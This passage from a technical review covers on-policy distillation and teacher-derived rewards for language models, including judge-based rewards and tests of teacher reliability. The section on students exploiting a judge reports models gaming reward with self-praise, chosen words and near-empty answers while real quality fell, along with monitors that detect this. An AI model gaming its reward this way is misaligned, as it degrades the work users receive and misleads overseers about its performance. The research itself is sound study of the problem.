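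The best value also depends on what you measure. *Distill Where the Student Goes* found that values from 0.002 to 0.02 worked well overall and that 0.2 held the student too close to its teacher. In the same sweep, language consistency improved as β rose from very small values, but the correctness score from a language-model judge peaked early and then fell steadily. Zhang and colleagues found that KDRL was also sensitive to its coefficient. On the MATH benchmark, it scored 78.9% at 0.001 but only 76.9% at 0.1, which is below GRPO's 78.5%. RLAD stayed between 80.2% and 80.5% for α from 0.3 to 0.7 and got worse towards either extreme.

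### Pushing past one teacher, or merging several

G-OPD, the λ-scaled distillation of Yang and colleagues, trains the student without a verifier. It adds (λ − 1) times each token's implicit reward to that token's log-ratio. If the reference policy is the starting student, λ = 1.25 initially changes the log-ratio for 58 from −1.61 to −2.01. The ordinary log-ratio shrinks to zero as the student approaches the teacher, but the extra term doesn't, so it keeps pushing the student in the direction that the teacher differs from the reference.

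In tests with a teacher of the same size and origin as the student, the original 4-billion-parameter model averaged 15.4 on four mathematics benchmarks and the teacher averaged 46.0. Ordinary distillation raised the student's score to 46.5, and λ = 1.25 raised it to 48.0. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score only to 46.9, so undertraining of the teacher doesn't fully explain the student's lead. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy fell, which the paper attributes to the student exploiting tokens with unusually large log-ratios. Responses also kept getting longer as λ rose above 1.

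With a larger, 30-billion-parameter teacher that averaged 59.7, scaling raised the 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6 to 45.3. The implicit reward is noisier here because some of the difference between a large teacher and a small reference reflects their size. Using an earlier version of the teacher as the reference removes the effect of size. Yang and colleagues found that this helped further in a test with a smaller pair of models, but it requires a checkpoint that developers often don't publish and another forward pass through a large model.

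Training can also use several teachers. If each scores only the problems in its own field, one teacher's low probability can't override the others, as it could in a geometric mean. Yang and colleagues trained separate mathematics and coding teachers from one model, then merged both back into it. Ordinary distillation scored 46.4 in mathematics and 60.6 in coding, close to the specialists' 46.0 and 61.2. Setting λ = 1.25 raised the scores to 47.7 and 62.0. A much simpler method, averaging the teachers' parameters and extrapolating from the original model, did slightly better in coding (62.6) but worse in mathematics (45.0).

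A single frozen teacher is easier to run and check, and it can be an old copy of the student. Thinking Machines fine-tuned a model on company documents, which raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model on general chat prompts then brought the instruction-following score back to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%.

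### What the teacher term buys

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that train the same student with the reward alone, with the teacher alone, and with both. Scores can be compared only within a row.

| Student and task | Before | Reward only | Teacher only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: 1.5B reasoning model, mathematics | 51.4 | 54.6 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| Xu and colleagues: 3B base model, mathematics | 21.3 | 31.3 | 30.8 | 32.5 |
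| *Distill Where the Student Goes*: 3B model, biomedical questions in several languages | 66.1 | 73.1 | 70.0 | 74.8 |

The combination scores one to two points higher than the better single method in every comparison. The teacher in the first row, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 72.5, so most of the gap between student and teacher remained. In the second row, distillation led early in training but then levelled off, and GRPO overtook it. This supports giving the teacher term a strong weight early in training and putting more weight on the reward later.

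The reward in the third row instead combines an automatic language check, overlap with a reference answer, and a judge model's score. Adding the teacher improved overlap the most, from 51.8% to 58.1%. The judge's score was slightly higher for the student trained on the reward alone (70.4% versus 69.0%), possibly because the judge gives long answers lower scores. According to the paper, the teacher also kept the student from switching to English, which lowered language consistency by up to 27 percentage points in one setting when the student was trained on the reward alone.

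The savings in compute look much larger than the gains in accuracy. The best-known figures come from the 2025 technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which Thinking Machines quote. The student model initially scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

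Thinking Machines ran their own version in October 2025. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base model on 400,000 problems with solutions from another model, which brought it to 60%, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then brought it to 70%. They estimated that this took 9 to 30 times less compute than further fine-tuning on two million problems, depending on whether one counts the compute used to produce the fine-tuning data. They extrapolated the figure for further fine-tuning from a trend, and did not compare against a reinforcement learning run of their own.

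They compared the two methods directly in a second experiment. They trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher to distill into a copy of the starting model. The copy matched the teacher in under ten steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. Anyone who already has the teacher gets this saving, but training the teacher took the 70 steps of reinforcement learning.

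Several large developers now use on-policy distillation. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites reports on DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3 and one from the Kimi team, and Wang and colleagues add GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2. This wide use shows that the method works at scale, but it doesn't show how much the method contributes to the finished models, because their training also includes other stages.

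### When direct reinforcement learning does better

Whether distillation works better than training the student directly depends heavily on the teacher. Chen and colleagues trained students of three sizes on two versions of an 8-billion-parameter teacher, one from before its own GRPO training and one from after. They trained other students with GRPO and no teacher. All runs made one pass over 7,496 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

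| Student | GRPO, no teacher | Best distillation, teacher before GRPO | Reverse KL, teacher after GRPO | TS-OPD, teacher after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 26.0 | 21.3 | 27.0 | 28.9 |
| 1.7B | 39.5 | 29.7 | 39.0 | 40.5 |
| 4B | 51.6 | 36.8 | 52.3 | 54.3 |

With the earlier teacher, every form of distillation scored lower than direct GRPO at every size. This is unsurprising, because that teacher scored only 38.0, less than the two larger students reached on their own. With the improved teacher, plain reverse KL scored within about a point of direct GRPO, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Most of these results come from a single training run, so differences of that size may be noise.

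TS-OPD, Chen and colleagues' method, chooses the training signal separately for each problem. Before training, the teacher and the student each try every problem eight times. If only the teacher succeeds, TS-OPD uses forward KL. If the student succeeds sometimes but less often than the teacher, it uses reverse KL. It skips all other problems. It also trains on only selected tokens in each response and adds a term that keeps the student's choices from narrowing too quickly.

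Forward KL suits the unsolved problems because reverse KL barely changes the scores of tokens that the student rarely picks. Suppose the student gives the right next token a probability of 0.001, the teacher gives it 0.9, and both put the rest on the same wrong token. The gradient on the right token's score has size 0.899 under forward KL and only 0.009 under reverse KL. In the experiments, forward KL helped students solve more problems they had never solved, while reverse KL did less harm to their performance on problems they could already partly solve.

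With plain reverse KL, training only on the selected problems lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 4.6 points, partly because it left fewer training steps. The choice of signal raised accuracy by more than this loss.

### Whether a teacher widens what a student can solve

Higher accuracy can mean that a student solves new problems or that it solves the same ones more reliably. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If training only improves reliability, the original student's pass@k should approach the trained student's as k grows.

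Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model with five different teachers, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The distilled students clearly outperformed the base model up to about 64 samples, but by 1,024 samples the base model had roughly caught up.

Cui and colleagues sampled 256 responses per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter student, before and after distillation, on the AIME contests of 2024 to 2026. For each problem that only the distilled student had solved, they drew 768 more responses from the original student and checked the reasoning by hand. After this check, no problem remained that only the distilled student could solve. The original student solved 73 problems, and the distilled students solved 65 and 63, depending on the teacher. But distillation raised the success rate on 84% to 91% of the problems that the original student could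 already solve, by 15 to 23 percentage points on average.

The counts of 73, 65 and 63 are not evidence that distillation made students lose the ability to solve some problems, because only the original student got extra attempts. Both teachers were also the same size as the student, and other developers had made them by applying reinforcement learning to the original student model. If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely, the student could learn few new solutions from these teachers. Wang and colleagues' larger teachers are a better test in this respect.

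When k is large, a model can reach the right answer by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Cui and colleagues' manual check addresses this for the disputed problems, but a pass@1024 curve based only on final answers can make the original model look more capable than it is.

A teacher can make a large difference at the sample sizes people use in practice. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with the 8-billion-parameter base model, pass@32 on the 2025 AIME was 24.1% before training, 48.5% after GRPO and 65.2% after KDRL. Chen and colleagues also found that TS-OPD solved more of the problems that the starting student had failed in every attempt than direct GRPO did, though with at most 16 attempts. The original models might solve many of these problems given hundreds more attempts, but a user who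 can make only a few is more likely to get a solution from the distilled student.

Yang and colleagues' results, in which some students beat their teachers, are consistent with this. They measure average accuracy per attempt, which can rise from 46.0 to 48.0 without the student becoming able to solve any new problems. The teachers in those experiments also came from the student's own starting model, and the student finished 14 points behind the larger teacher. So a student can become more reliable than a teacher of its own size, but the results don't show that it gains abilities neither model had.

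Thinking Machines point out that reverse KL can only select among outputs the starting student already has some chance of producing, while fine-tuning on a teacher's text can introduce new ones. If the teacher uses methods that the student never uses, fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions should come first. On-policy distillation can then make the student use those methods more reliably.

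## Rewards made from a teacher's text or judgement

The methods in the previous section need the teacher's probability for each token the student writes. Many commercial models return only text, and a teacher with a different vocabulary can't score the student's tokens directly. In either case, a developer can still build a reward from the teacher's text or from its judgement of the student's work. Each rollout then gets a single number, which GRPO converts into an advantage as it would a verifier's score.

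Such a reward can raise the odds of a style far above the ratio that a KL penalty towards the teacher would preserve. With β now as the weight of the penalty towards the reference policy, a bonus of 0.3 for the teacher's style multiplies that style's odds by about 20 at β = 0.1 and by about ten trillion at β = 0.01.

We can compare these rewards using the multiplication problem from earlier. Suppose the teacher's solution is the first line below, and the student writes the other two.

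| Solution | Text |
|---|---|
| Teacher's | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408 |
| Subtraction (correct) | 17 × 25 = 425, 425 − 17 = 408 |
| Look-alike (wrong) | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, 340 + 58 = 398 |

### Resemblance to the whole solution

The most literal reward measures how much of the teacher's text reappears in the student's. One way to do this uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If z is the teacher's solution and y is the student's,

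r(y) = length of LCS(y, z) / length of the longer text

If each number and symbol counts as one token and commas are ignored, the teacher's solution has 15 tokens. The look-alike shares 12 of them and scores 0.80. The subtraction solution shares six (17, ×, =, 17, = and 408) and scores 0.40, so the wrong answer gets twice the reward of the correct one.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, tested a reward of this kind on open-ended instructions. They used BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share. A 3-billion-parameter base model trained with this reward averaged 23.8 on five benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of reference answers did better, averaging 26.7, and a reward for selected keywords from the references reached 28.3.

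### Matching the teacher's tools

A looser reward keeps only some features of the teacher's solution. Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MENTOR*, did this for small models that solve mathematics problems with a set of calculator functions. Their teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote solutions that call these functions, and they kept about 1,270 whose final answer was correct. The student's reward is

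R = 0.7 · R_c + 0.3 · R_a + 0.1 · R_v

R_c is 1 if the student's final answer is correct. R_a is 1 if the student uses exactly the same set of tools as the teacher, in any order and any number of times. R_v is 1 if every tool call runs without an error.

Suppose the student uses these tools for 17 × 24, and in the look-alike solution it miscopies 68 as 58 when it calls the addition tool. That solution still uses multiplication and addition, like the teacher, so its R_a is 1. The subtraction solution uses a different pair of tools, so its R_a is 0. All the calls run. Without R_c, the look-alike would score higher, 0.4 to 0.1, but with R_c the subtraction solution scores higher, 0.8 to 0.4.

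Choi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student with several versions of the reward:

| Reward | Mathematics | Questions needing a search tool | Similarity to teacher's tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 25.9 | 18.2 | 82.5 |
| Same tools and valid calls, no correctness | 24.6 | 14.0 | 78.7 |
| Correctness, valid calls and an exact copy of the teacher's calls | 26.8 | 18.2 | 85.9 |
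| MENTOR | 28.0 | 21.1 | 88.6 |

Removing the correctness reward led to the lowest accuracy and the tool use least like the teacher's. Rewarding only exact copies of the teacher's calls, including their order and arguments, did worse than rewarding use of the same set of tools. The student never saw the search tool in training, so the third column suggests that the looser reward also transfers better. However, each version was trained only once, and some of these gaps are small enough to be noise.

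Students trained on correctness alone gradually stopped using tools, and the teacher term in the reward prevented this. But raising the term's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy on all three groups of benchmarks, while bringing the student's tool use slightly closer to the teacher's.

Filtering the teacher's solutions by final answer removes clear failures, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a correct solution can still use more tools than it needs. If the teacher habitually checks its work with a second calculation, R_a counts the extra tool as part of the target.

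### Prototypes of expert reasoning

Pan, Chen and colleagues, in *Prototype Entropy Alignment*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, reward something more abstract than words or tools. They compare the places where the student is uncertain with the places where stronger models were uncertain in good solutions. The measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

where the sum runs over possible next tokens v. It is high where a model spreads its probability over many alternatives.

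For each expert solution, the method marks the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, divides the solution into ten equal segments, and records the share of marked tokens in each segment. Clustering these profiles gives 15 averages, called prototypes. Each prototype has a quality score S from a reward model. During training, the method computes the same kind of profile for each student rollout and finds its distance d from the nearest prototype. The reward is then

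- S, if d is below a threshold
- a fixed bonus, if d is above the threshold but the reward model rates the response highly
- −κ · d otherwise, where κ sets the size of the penalty.

This reward does not depend on wording, but it does not depend on the answer either. If the student writes the look-alike and is uncertain in the same places as the experts, it earns the full prototype score for an answer of 398. When it writes the subtraction solution, it may be uncertain in different places, and it then gets a penalty unless another prototype fits or the reward model prevents this. The method also needs token probabilities to compute entropy, so a developer who has only a teacher's text would have to run another model on that text to get them.

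The results depend heavily on the student. For a 7-billion-parameter model already trained for long reasoning, the prototype reward alone raised accuracy on AIME problems from 47.1% to 55.3%, while the correctness reward alone left it almost unchanged at 46.9%. For an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size, the prototype reward alone lowered accuracy on the AMC, an easier competition, from 42.3% to 40.3%. The correctness reward alone raised it to 45.8%, and the two rewards together raised it to 48.7%.

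Pan and colleagues also trained with a fixed set of prototypes. The reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, so an abstract target doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Their full method regularly adds new profiles from highly rated student responses, and its accuracy and reward rose together. But the ratings come from the reward model, so this version relies on a judge as well as on the experts' solutions.

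### Tasks without an answer key

Developers can always add a correctness term to the reward for mathematics because the answers can be checked, but they can't do this for requests to explain a medical condition or draft a letter. For such requests, Jiang and colleagues' method, RLVRR, uses two scores based on reference answers written by another model (GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments).

The first score covers content. A language model lists the key points that an answer must address, and for each point it extracts keywords from the reference. These make up about 15% of the reference's text. A program then lists the keywords that appear in the reference and in the student's response, keeping their order and any repetitions. For M key points,

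content reward = (1/M) · Σ length of LCS(reference keywords, student keywords) / length of the longer keyword list

The second score covers style. The language model writes short Python checks for properties of the reference, such as length and formatting, and gives each check a weight. The style score is the sum of the weights of the checks the response passes, and the total reward is the average of the two scores.

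Suppose the model extracts three key points from the teacher's solution to 17 × 24: splitting 24 (keywords 20 and 4), the partial products (340 and 68) and the answer (408). The look-alike gets 1 for the split, 0.5 for the products because it contains 340 but not 68, and 0 for the answer. Its content score is 0.50. The subtraction solution contains only 408, so it scores 0.33. If the model hadn't listed the split as a key point, the subtraction solution would have scored higher, 0.50 to 0.25. The result therefore depends on whether the key points describe what a good answer must contain or how the teacher happened to reach it.

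Style checks can widen the gap. If two equally weighted checks test for a length of 12 to 18 tokens and for fitting on a single line, the look-alike passes both, but the ten-token subtraction solution passes only the second. The wrong answer then gets a total reward of 0.75, and the correct one gets 0.42.

Using several references should help, because the method takes the best match for each key point. With a second reference that uses 17 × 25, the subtraction solution would get full marks for content. Jiang and colleagues used three references, but the average rose only slightly, from 30.7 with a single reference to 31.1.

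Other parts of the design mattered much more. Counting only the percentage of keywords present, without regard to order or repetition, lowered the average to 17.8, because the student wrote very long answers to include as many keywords as possible. Dividing by the longer keyword list discourages this padding. Removing the content reward lowered the average to 18.1, while removing the style reward lowered it only to 28.3.

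Removing the style reward also lowered some scores more than others. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers, the score fell from 35.3 to 28.5. On IFEval, where programs check whether the response follows instructions, it fell only from 37.7 to 36.6. At least part of the style reward's benefit therefore seems to come from judge models giving higher scores to answers presented like the references.

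Keeping the two scores separate lets a developer reduce the weight on style without losing the teacher's content. The separation is imperfect because keyword order can reflect how the reference is organised, and Jiang and colleagues note that the content reward implicitly captures tone. The content reward is less harmful in mathematics than the worked example might suggest. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with RLVRR gave an average of 51.1 on six benchmarks, compared with 51.9 for checking the answers directly.

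### The teacher as judge

A teacher can also read the student's response and say whether it is good. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask a judge model whether a student's Python program solves a problem and allow only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. At their settings, the score is

s = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

with any score below 0.35 set to zero. This needs the judge's probabilities for two words, but a developer with access only to text could ask for a numerical grade instead. The judge doesn't have to share the student's vocabulary, and it writes no solution of its own for the student to resemble.

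In the multiplication example, a judge that misses the slip might give 0.85 to the look-alike, whose method is familiar, and 0.70 to the subtraction solution. A judge that notices the 58 might give the look-alike 0.20, which the threshold turns into zero. So which solution scores higher depends on how well the judge can check arithmetic.

Shen and colleagues tested how well models distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, using 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect student answer to each. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge scored the correct answer higher 88.0% of the time. Ranking the same pairs by the average log-probability that the model assigned to the answer's tokens put the correct answer first 81.5% of the time. The difference was much larger for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, at 85.0% for its judgements and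 49.5%, about chance, for its log-probabilities. A teacher that can recognise correct answers therefore doesn't necessarily assign them higher probability.

With the Qwen3 judge, a 125-million-parameter student reached the following accuracies on GSM8K:

| Reward | Problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | About 7,400 labelled | 30.5% |
| Judge | The same problems, labels unused | 29.2% |
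| Judge | About 385,000 unlabelled | 33.1% |
| Answer key | The labelled set and the larger set, with its labels | 36.0% |

On the same problems, the judge's rewards worked nearly as well as the answer key's, and using easily obtained unlabelled problems more than made up for the difference. Shen and colleagues also reached 40.7% without an answer-key reward by adding a second model that ranks solutions. But that model had been trained on GSM8K's labels, so the higher figure isn't evidence that distillation works without labels. All the students had also first been fine-tuned on labelled solutions.

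A second student, with 350 million parameters, collapsed when it was trained on the judge's reward alone. It learned to write almost no code, sometimes just a number, and the judge scored these responses far above reasonable programs with a wrong result. Adding the answer-key reward on labelled problems generally kept training stable. Giving zero to programs of fewer than four lines helped in one setting, but in others it led to rewards of zero throughout and another collapse.

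### A judge score that checks correctness

*OPOD* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge less freedom. It trains one model on text, images and audio, with a separate teacher for each, and adds two teacher scores to the ordinary task reward. These scores require the teacher's probabilities but apply to the whole response. The method also uses a separate token-level penalty.

The first score is the average log-probability that the teacher gives to the tokens of the student's final answer. It counts only if the answer is correct, and its lower limit is −2. The second score measures whether the student's reasoning makes the correct answer more likely under the teacher:

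B = log π_T(correct answer | problem, student's reasoning) − log π_T(correct answer | problem)

B is limited to between −2 and 2 and counts for every rollout, so useful reasoning can earn some reward even when the final answer is wrong. Each score has a weight of 0.2.

Suppose the teacher gives 408 a probability of 0.3 when it sees only the problem, 0.9 after the subtraction student's reasoning, and 0.02 after "340 + 58 =". With a task reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the subtraction solution totals 1.20 and the look-alike −0.40. The reasoning score ranks this pair correctly because it compares each solution with the correct answer rather than with the teacher's own text.

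The correctness gate does not guarantee that correct answers earn more than wrong ones. A log-probability is never positive, so the first score lowers the reward of correct answers to which the teacher assigns low probability and leaves wrong answers at zero. The task reward has to keep correct answers ahead. In the extreme case, a correct rollout can receive 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, while a wrong one receives 0.4 for reasoning that the teacher rates as helpful. The weights allow this, though the teacher would have to misjudge both rollouts badly.

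In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with a 30-billion-parameter student, removing both scores lowered the average over twelve benchmarks from 70.8 to 68.8. Removing only the answer score lowered it to 69.4, and removing only the reasoning score lowered it to 69.2. Each configuration had a single run.

### How students exploit a judge's preferences

For open-ended tasks, the judge usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Its score can still include preferences that aren't on the list. It is difficult to study the effect in an ordinary training run, because nobody knows the response's true quality or which preference caused a change. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known preferences on purpose:

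training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 · b

Here b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself, and a particular format. A 4-billion-parameter student was trained with each feature on both instruction following and health questions, and the ordinary judge's score was tracked separately.

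In six of the eight runs, the student learned to exploit the feature. The training reward kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. The student did not exploit the feature in the other two runs (blessings in instruction following and the special format in health answers), possibly because it rarely produced those features by chance.

Exploitation began at step 68 in the earliest run and step 478 in the latest. It started sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good responses during the first 60 steps. Self-praise was more common in poor responses at first, and students took more than 450 steps to exploit it on both tasks. With only six runs, this pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, a teacher's mannerisms are easy to exploit because they tend to occur in its good answers.

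The students trained with the self-praise bonus also got worse at their tasks. On the health benchmark, the student scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, and 36.1 after training with the bonus. On the instruction-following benchmark, the scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, the self-praising student from the instruction task scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 of the student trained without a bonus. Arena-Hard also uses a judge model, which is a weak check on the first judge because the two may share some preferences.

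An added bonus of 0.5 is larger and cleaner than most natural biases, so these runs show what can happen rather than how often it does. They can also be used to test monitoring. An AI agent that could compare prompts, responses and visible scores across the training logs found the start of exploitation in all six runs, with a total error of 120 steps. A monitor that examined each step on its own missed it in three runs.

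An earlier proposal addresses the incentive itself. Reward Calibration from Demonstration, which Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-Optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, trains the student to earn the same reward as a human demonstration instead of the highest possible reward. One simple way to write the objective is

new reward = −|r(student's response) − r(demonstration)|

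In three language tasks, Rita and colleagues trained models to match the reward score of a human demonstration. This reduced over-optimisation and performed as well as carefully tuned baselines. A teacher's solution could replace the human demonstration. If the judge scores the teacher's solution to 17 × 24 at 0.90, the student gains nothing by praising itself until it scores 0.99. But the look-alike at 0.85 is still closer to the target than the subtraction solution at 0.70, so the method limits how much the student can inflate its score but doesn't make the judge's scores more accurate. It also doesn't reward the student for outdoing a mediocre demonstration.

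### Exposure to the teacher's manner

We can see how strongly a reward favours the teacher's style by comparing two correct solutions, one identical to the teacher's and one that uses subtraction. For OPOD, we assume the teacher gives the answer 408 a probability of 0.98 after its own reasoning.

| Reward | Correct, teacher's method | Correct, subtraction | Wrong look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the whole solution | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
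| RLVRR, content and style | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Same tools and valid calls, no correctness | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| MENTOR | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Judge that overlooks the slip | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| OPOD | 1.23 | 1.20 | −0.40 |

Rewarding overlap with the teacher's whole solution exposes the student most to the teacher's style, because every word and layout choice affects the reward. RLVRR with its style checks comes next, although a developer can give those checks less weight. MENTOR passes on the teacher's choice of tools but not its wording, and prototypes pass on only information about where the experts were uncertain. A judge passes on its preferences about text, which may differ from how it writes and are harder to list in advance. OPOD's scores favour the teacher's method least in this example, because the teacher rates the subtraction argument nearly as convincing as its own.

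A correctness term ranks the right answer above the look-alike, but the reward can still favor some correct solutions over others. In a GRPO group with three correct solutions by the teacher's method and one by subtraction, the subtraction solution gets an advantage of −1.73 under MENTOR, the same as the wrong answer in the first GRPO example. It also gets −1.73 under OPOD, even though the gap in reward is only 0.03, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap.

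## Checking a teacher against correct answers before relying on it

A teacher term helps only if the teacher tends to score this student's correct rollouts above its incorrect ones. Benchmark results can't show whether it does, because they measure the answers a model writes itself, while in training the teacher scores another model's text.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that distilling from a teacher with slightly higher benchmark scores made a student worse. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had already improved, and the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The student fell back almost exactly to its level from before the reinforcement learning, as it also did when its own earlier checkpoint was the teacher. The larger model apparently favoured the same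 kind of reasoning as the old checkpoint, so its feedback removed what the student had gained.

### Informativeness

Wang and colleagues propose a direct test. Sample rollouts from the student, mark them with a verifier, and average the teacher's log-ratio over the tokens of each rollout. Then

informativeness = mean log-ratio of correct rollouts − mean log-ratio of incorrect rollouts

Suppose three correct rollouts have mean log-ratios of −0.10, −0.20 and −0.15, and five incorrect ones have −0.30, −0.25, −0.40, −0.05 and −0.50. The two averages are −0.15 and −0.30, so informativeness is +0.15. The values are negative because the student mostly samples tokens to which it assigns high probability, but only the difference between the two averages matters.

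A positive average can hide bad individual cases. Here, the incorrect rollout at −0.05 outscores every correct one. It therefore helps to also compare each correct rollout with each incorrect one. The correct rollout scores higher in 12 of the 15 pairs. This fraction, 0.80, is the AUROC, and chance would give 0.5.

Eight rollouts are also too few. The standard error of the +0.15 is about 0.08, so the true value could easily be zero. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) runs a similar check on 120 rollouts, using differences in probability instead of log-probability, and gets AUROCs of 0.704 and 0.690 for two teachers. Only 17 of the rollouts were correct, so the standard error of each AUROC is roughly 0.07. Both teachers are probably better than chance, but the check can't show which is better, and the paper draws no strong conclusion from the difference.

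Pooling rollouts from different problems can reverse the result. Suppose the student solves an easy problem nine times out of ten and a hard one once out of ten.

| Problem | Correct rollouts | Incorrect rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, averaging −0.10 | 1, at −0.05 |
| Hard | 1, at −0.45 | 9, averaging −0.40 |

The teacher favours the wrong answers by 0.05 on each of the two problems. But the pooled informativeness is +0.23, because the two models agree more on the easy problem and the student is also right more often there. Wang and colleagues' formula doesn't separate problems, so a developer should compute the difference within each problem and then average the differences.

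### The strongest of four teachers

Wang and colleagues used the measure to explain a surprising result. Their student was the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Their four teachers were the ordinary post-trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a version of each trained further with GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter GRPO model was the strongest, averaging 65.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.2 for the smaller GRPO model.

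In the training curves, the strongest teacher produced the worst student, and informativeness on a validation set roughly matched the outcomes:

| Teacher | Informativeness during training | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B and 4B, ordinary | Near zero | Fast early gains, then a plateau on hard problems |
| 1.7B after GRPO | Negative at first, later positive | Best final accuracy |
| 4B after GRPO | Negative throughout | Early drops and a low ceiling |

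A teacher with excellent arithmetic can score below zero because the log-ratio also depends on wording. If the student's correct rollouts contain more wording that is unlikely under the teacher, their average log-ratio can be lower than that of the incorrect ones. In a rollout of 1,000 tokens, an error with a log-ratio of −1.61 lowers the average by less than 0.002. Wang and colleagues also found that students can exploit this averaging by changing the length of their answers.

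The evidence is weaker than the curves suggest. According to the paper's text, the student of the strongest teacher stayed near 2% on the 2025 AIME throughout training, but the results table lists 13.5% for the same pair of models with the same clipping of extreme log-ratios. In that table, the student's average over seven benchmarks is 28.1 with the strongest teacher and 28.6 with the smaller GRPO teacher, a difference of only half a point. The ranking also reversed when the student was the post-trained 1.7-billion-parameter model. The larger GRPO teacher then did better by about one point, averaged over four competitions.

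The best teacher began with negative informativeness, so a developer who tested all four teachers only once, before training, would have rejected it. Informativeness described these runs well during training, but four teachers and one student are not enough to show that developers can use it to choose a teacher in advance.

A positive value does not guarantee success either. Li and colleagues found that even when students failed to improve, their teachers' scores correlated with correctness over whole rollouts. They suggest that such a teacher's scores may be almost flat around the student's current behaviour, so small changes to individual tokens bring no reward.

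Li and colleagues' other diagnostic is the overlap between the student's and teacher's most likely next tokens on the student's text. It rose from 72% to 91% in successful runs and stagnated in failing ones. When the overlap starts low, they also recommend first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's solutions.

### Testing single tokens

A finer test is whether the teacher gives higher probability to the tokens that lead to correct answers. Armandpour and colleagues group rollouts that share the same beginning, record which token each one chose next, and count how many then reached the right answer. Suppose 95% of rollouts that continue "17 × 4 =" with 68 end correctly, and 25% of those that continue with 58 do too, because the student sometimes corrects the mistake. If the student gives each token a probability of 0.5, it succeeds 60% of the time from this point. Using the teacher's probabilities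 of 0.9 and 0.1 for this one token would raise that to 88%.

A choice of wording that doesn't affect the answer gets a difference in success rate of zero, however large the log-ratio. This is the measure's main advantage over informativeness. But many rollouts have to pass through exactly the same text before the success rates are reliable, so the measure is best suited to studying a few problems closely.

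A privileged teacher needs an additional control because the size of its corrections does not measure their quality. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) compared teachers that saw correct and incorrect solutions to the same 500 problems. In a vision-language test, the average KL divergence between student and teacher was 0.15 with a correct solution and 0.16 with an incorrect one. The corrections were also similar in direction, although they differed more near the end of the rollout, where the wrong answer appears. In a text-only test, even a solution to an unrelated problem produced about half the usual divergence (0.09 versus 0.19). Much of the apparent guidance from the solution therefore comes from the format of the teacher's prompt.

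### Testing the teacher on every prompt

A teacher that is reliable on average can still be wrong about particular problems. In *Verify Before You Distill*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) test for this during training. For each prompt, the teacher writes three solutions and a verifier checks them. If at least two are correct, the student learns only from the teacher's log-ratios. Otherwise, it learns only from the verifier, through a form of GRPO.

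Three solutions give only a rough estimate. A teacher that solves a problem 30% of the time still passes the test in 22% of cases, and one that solves it 80% of the time fails it in 10% of cases.

The teacher's confidence in its own answers is a poor substitute for checking them against correct answers, though using it takes less work. Zhang, Sun and colleagues sampled ten teacher responses to each of 2,400 mathematics prompts and 2,400 code prompts, then tested whether confidence could separate prompts that the teacher solved at least 70% of the time from the rest. The AUROC was 0.73 in mathematics and 0.51 in code, which is no better than guessing.

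They trained separate students for mathematics, code and instruction following. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks.

| | 4B student | 35B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9 | 58.7 |
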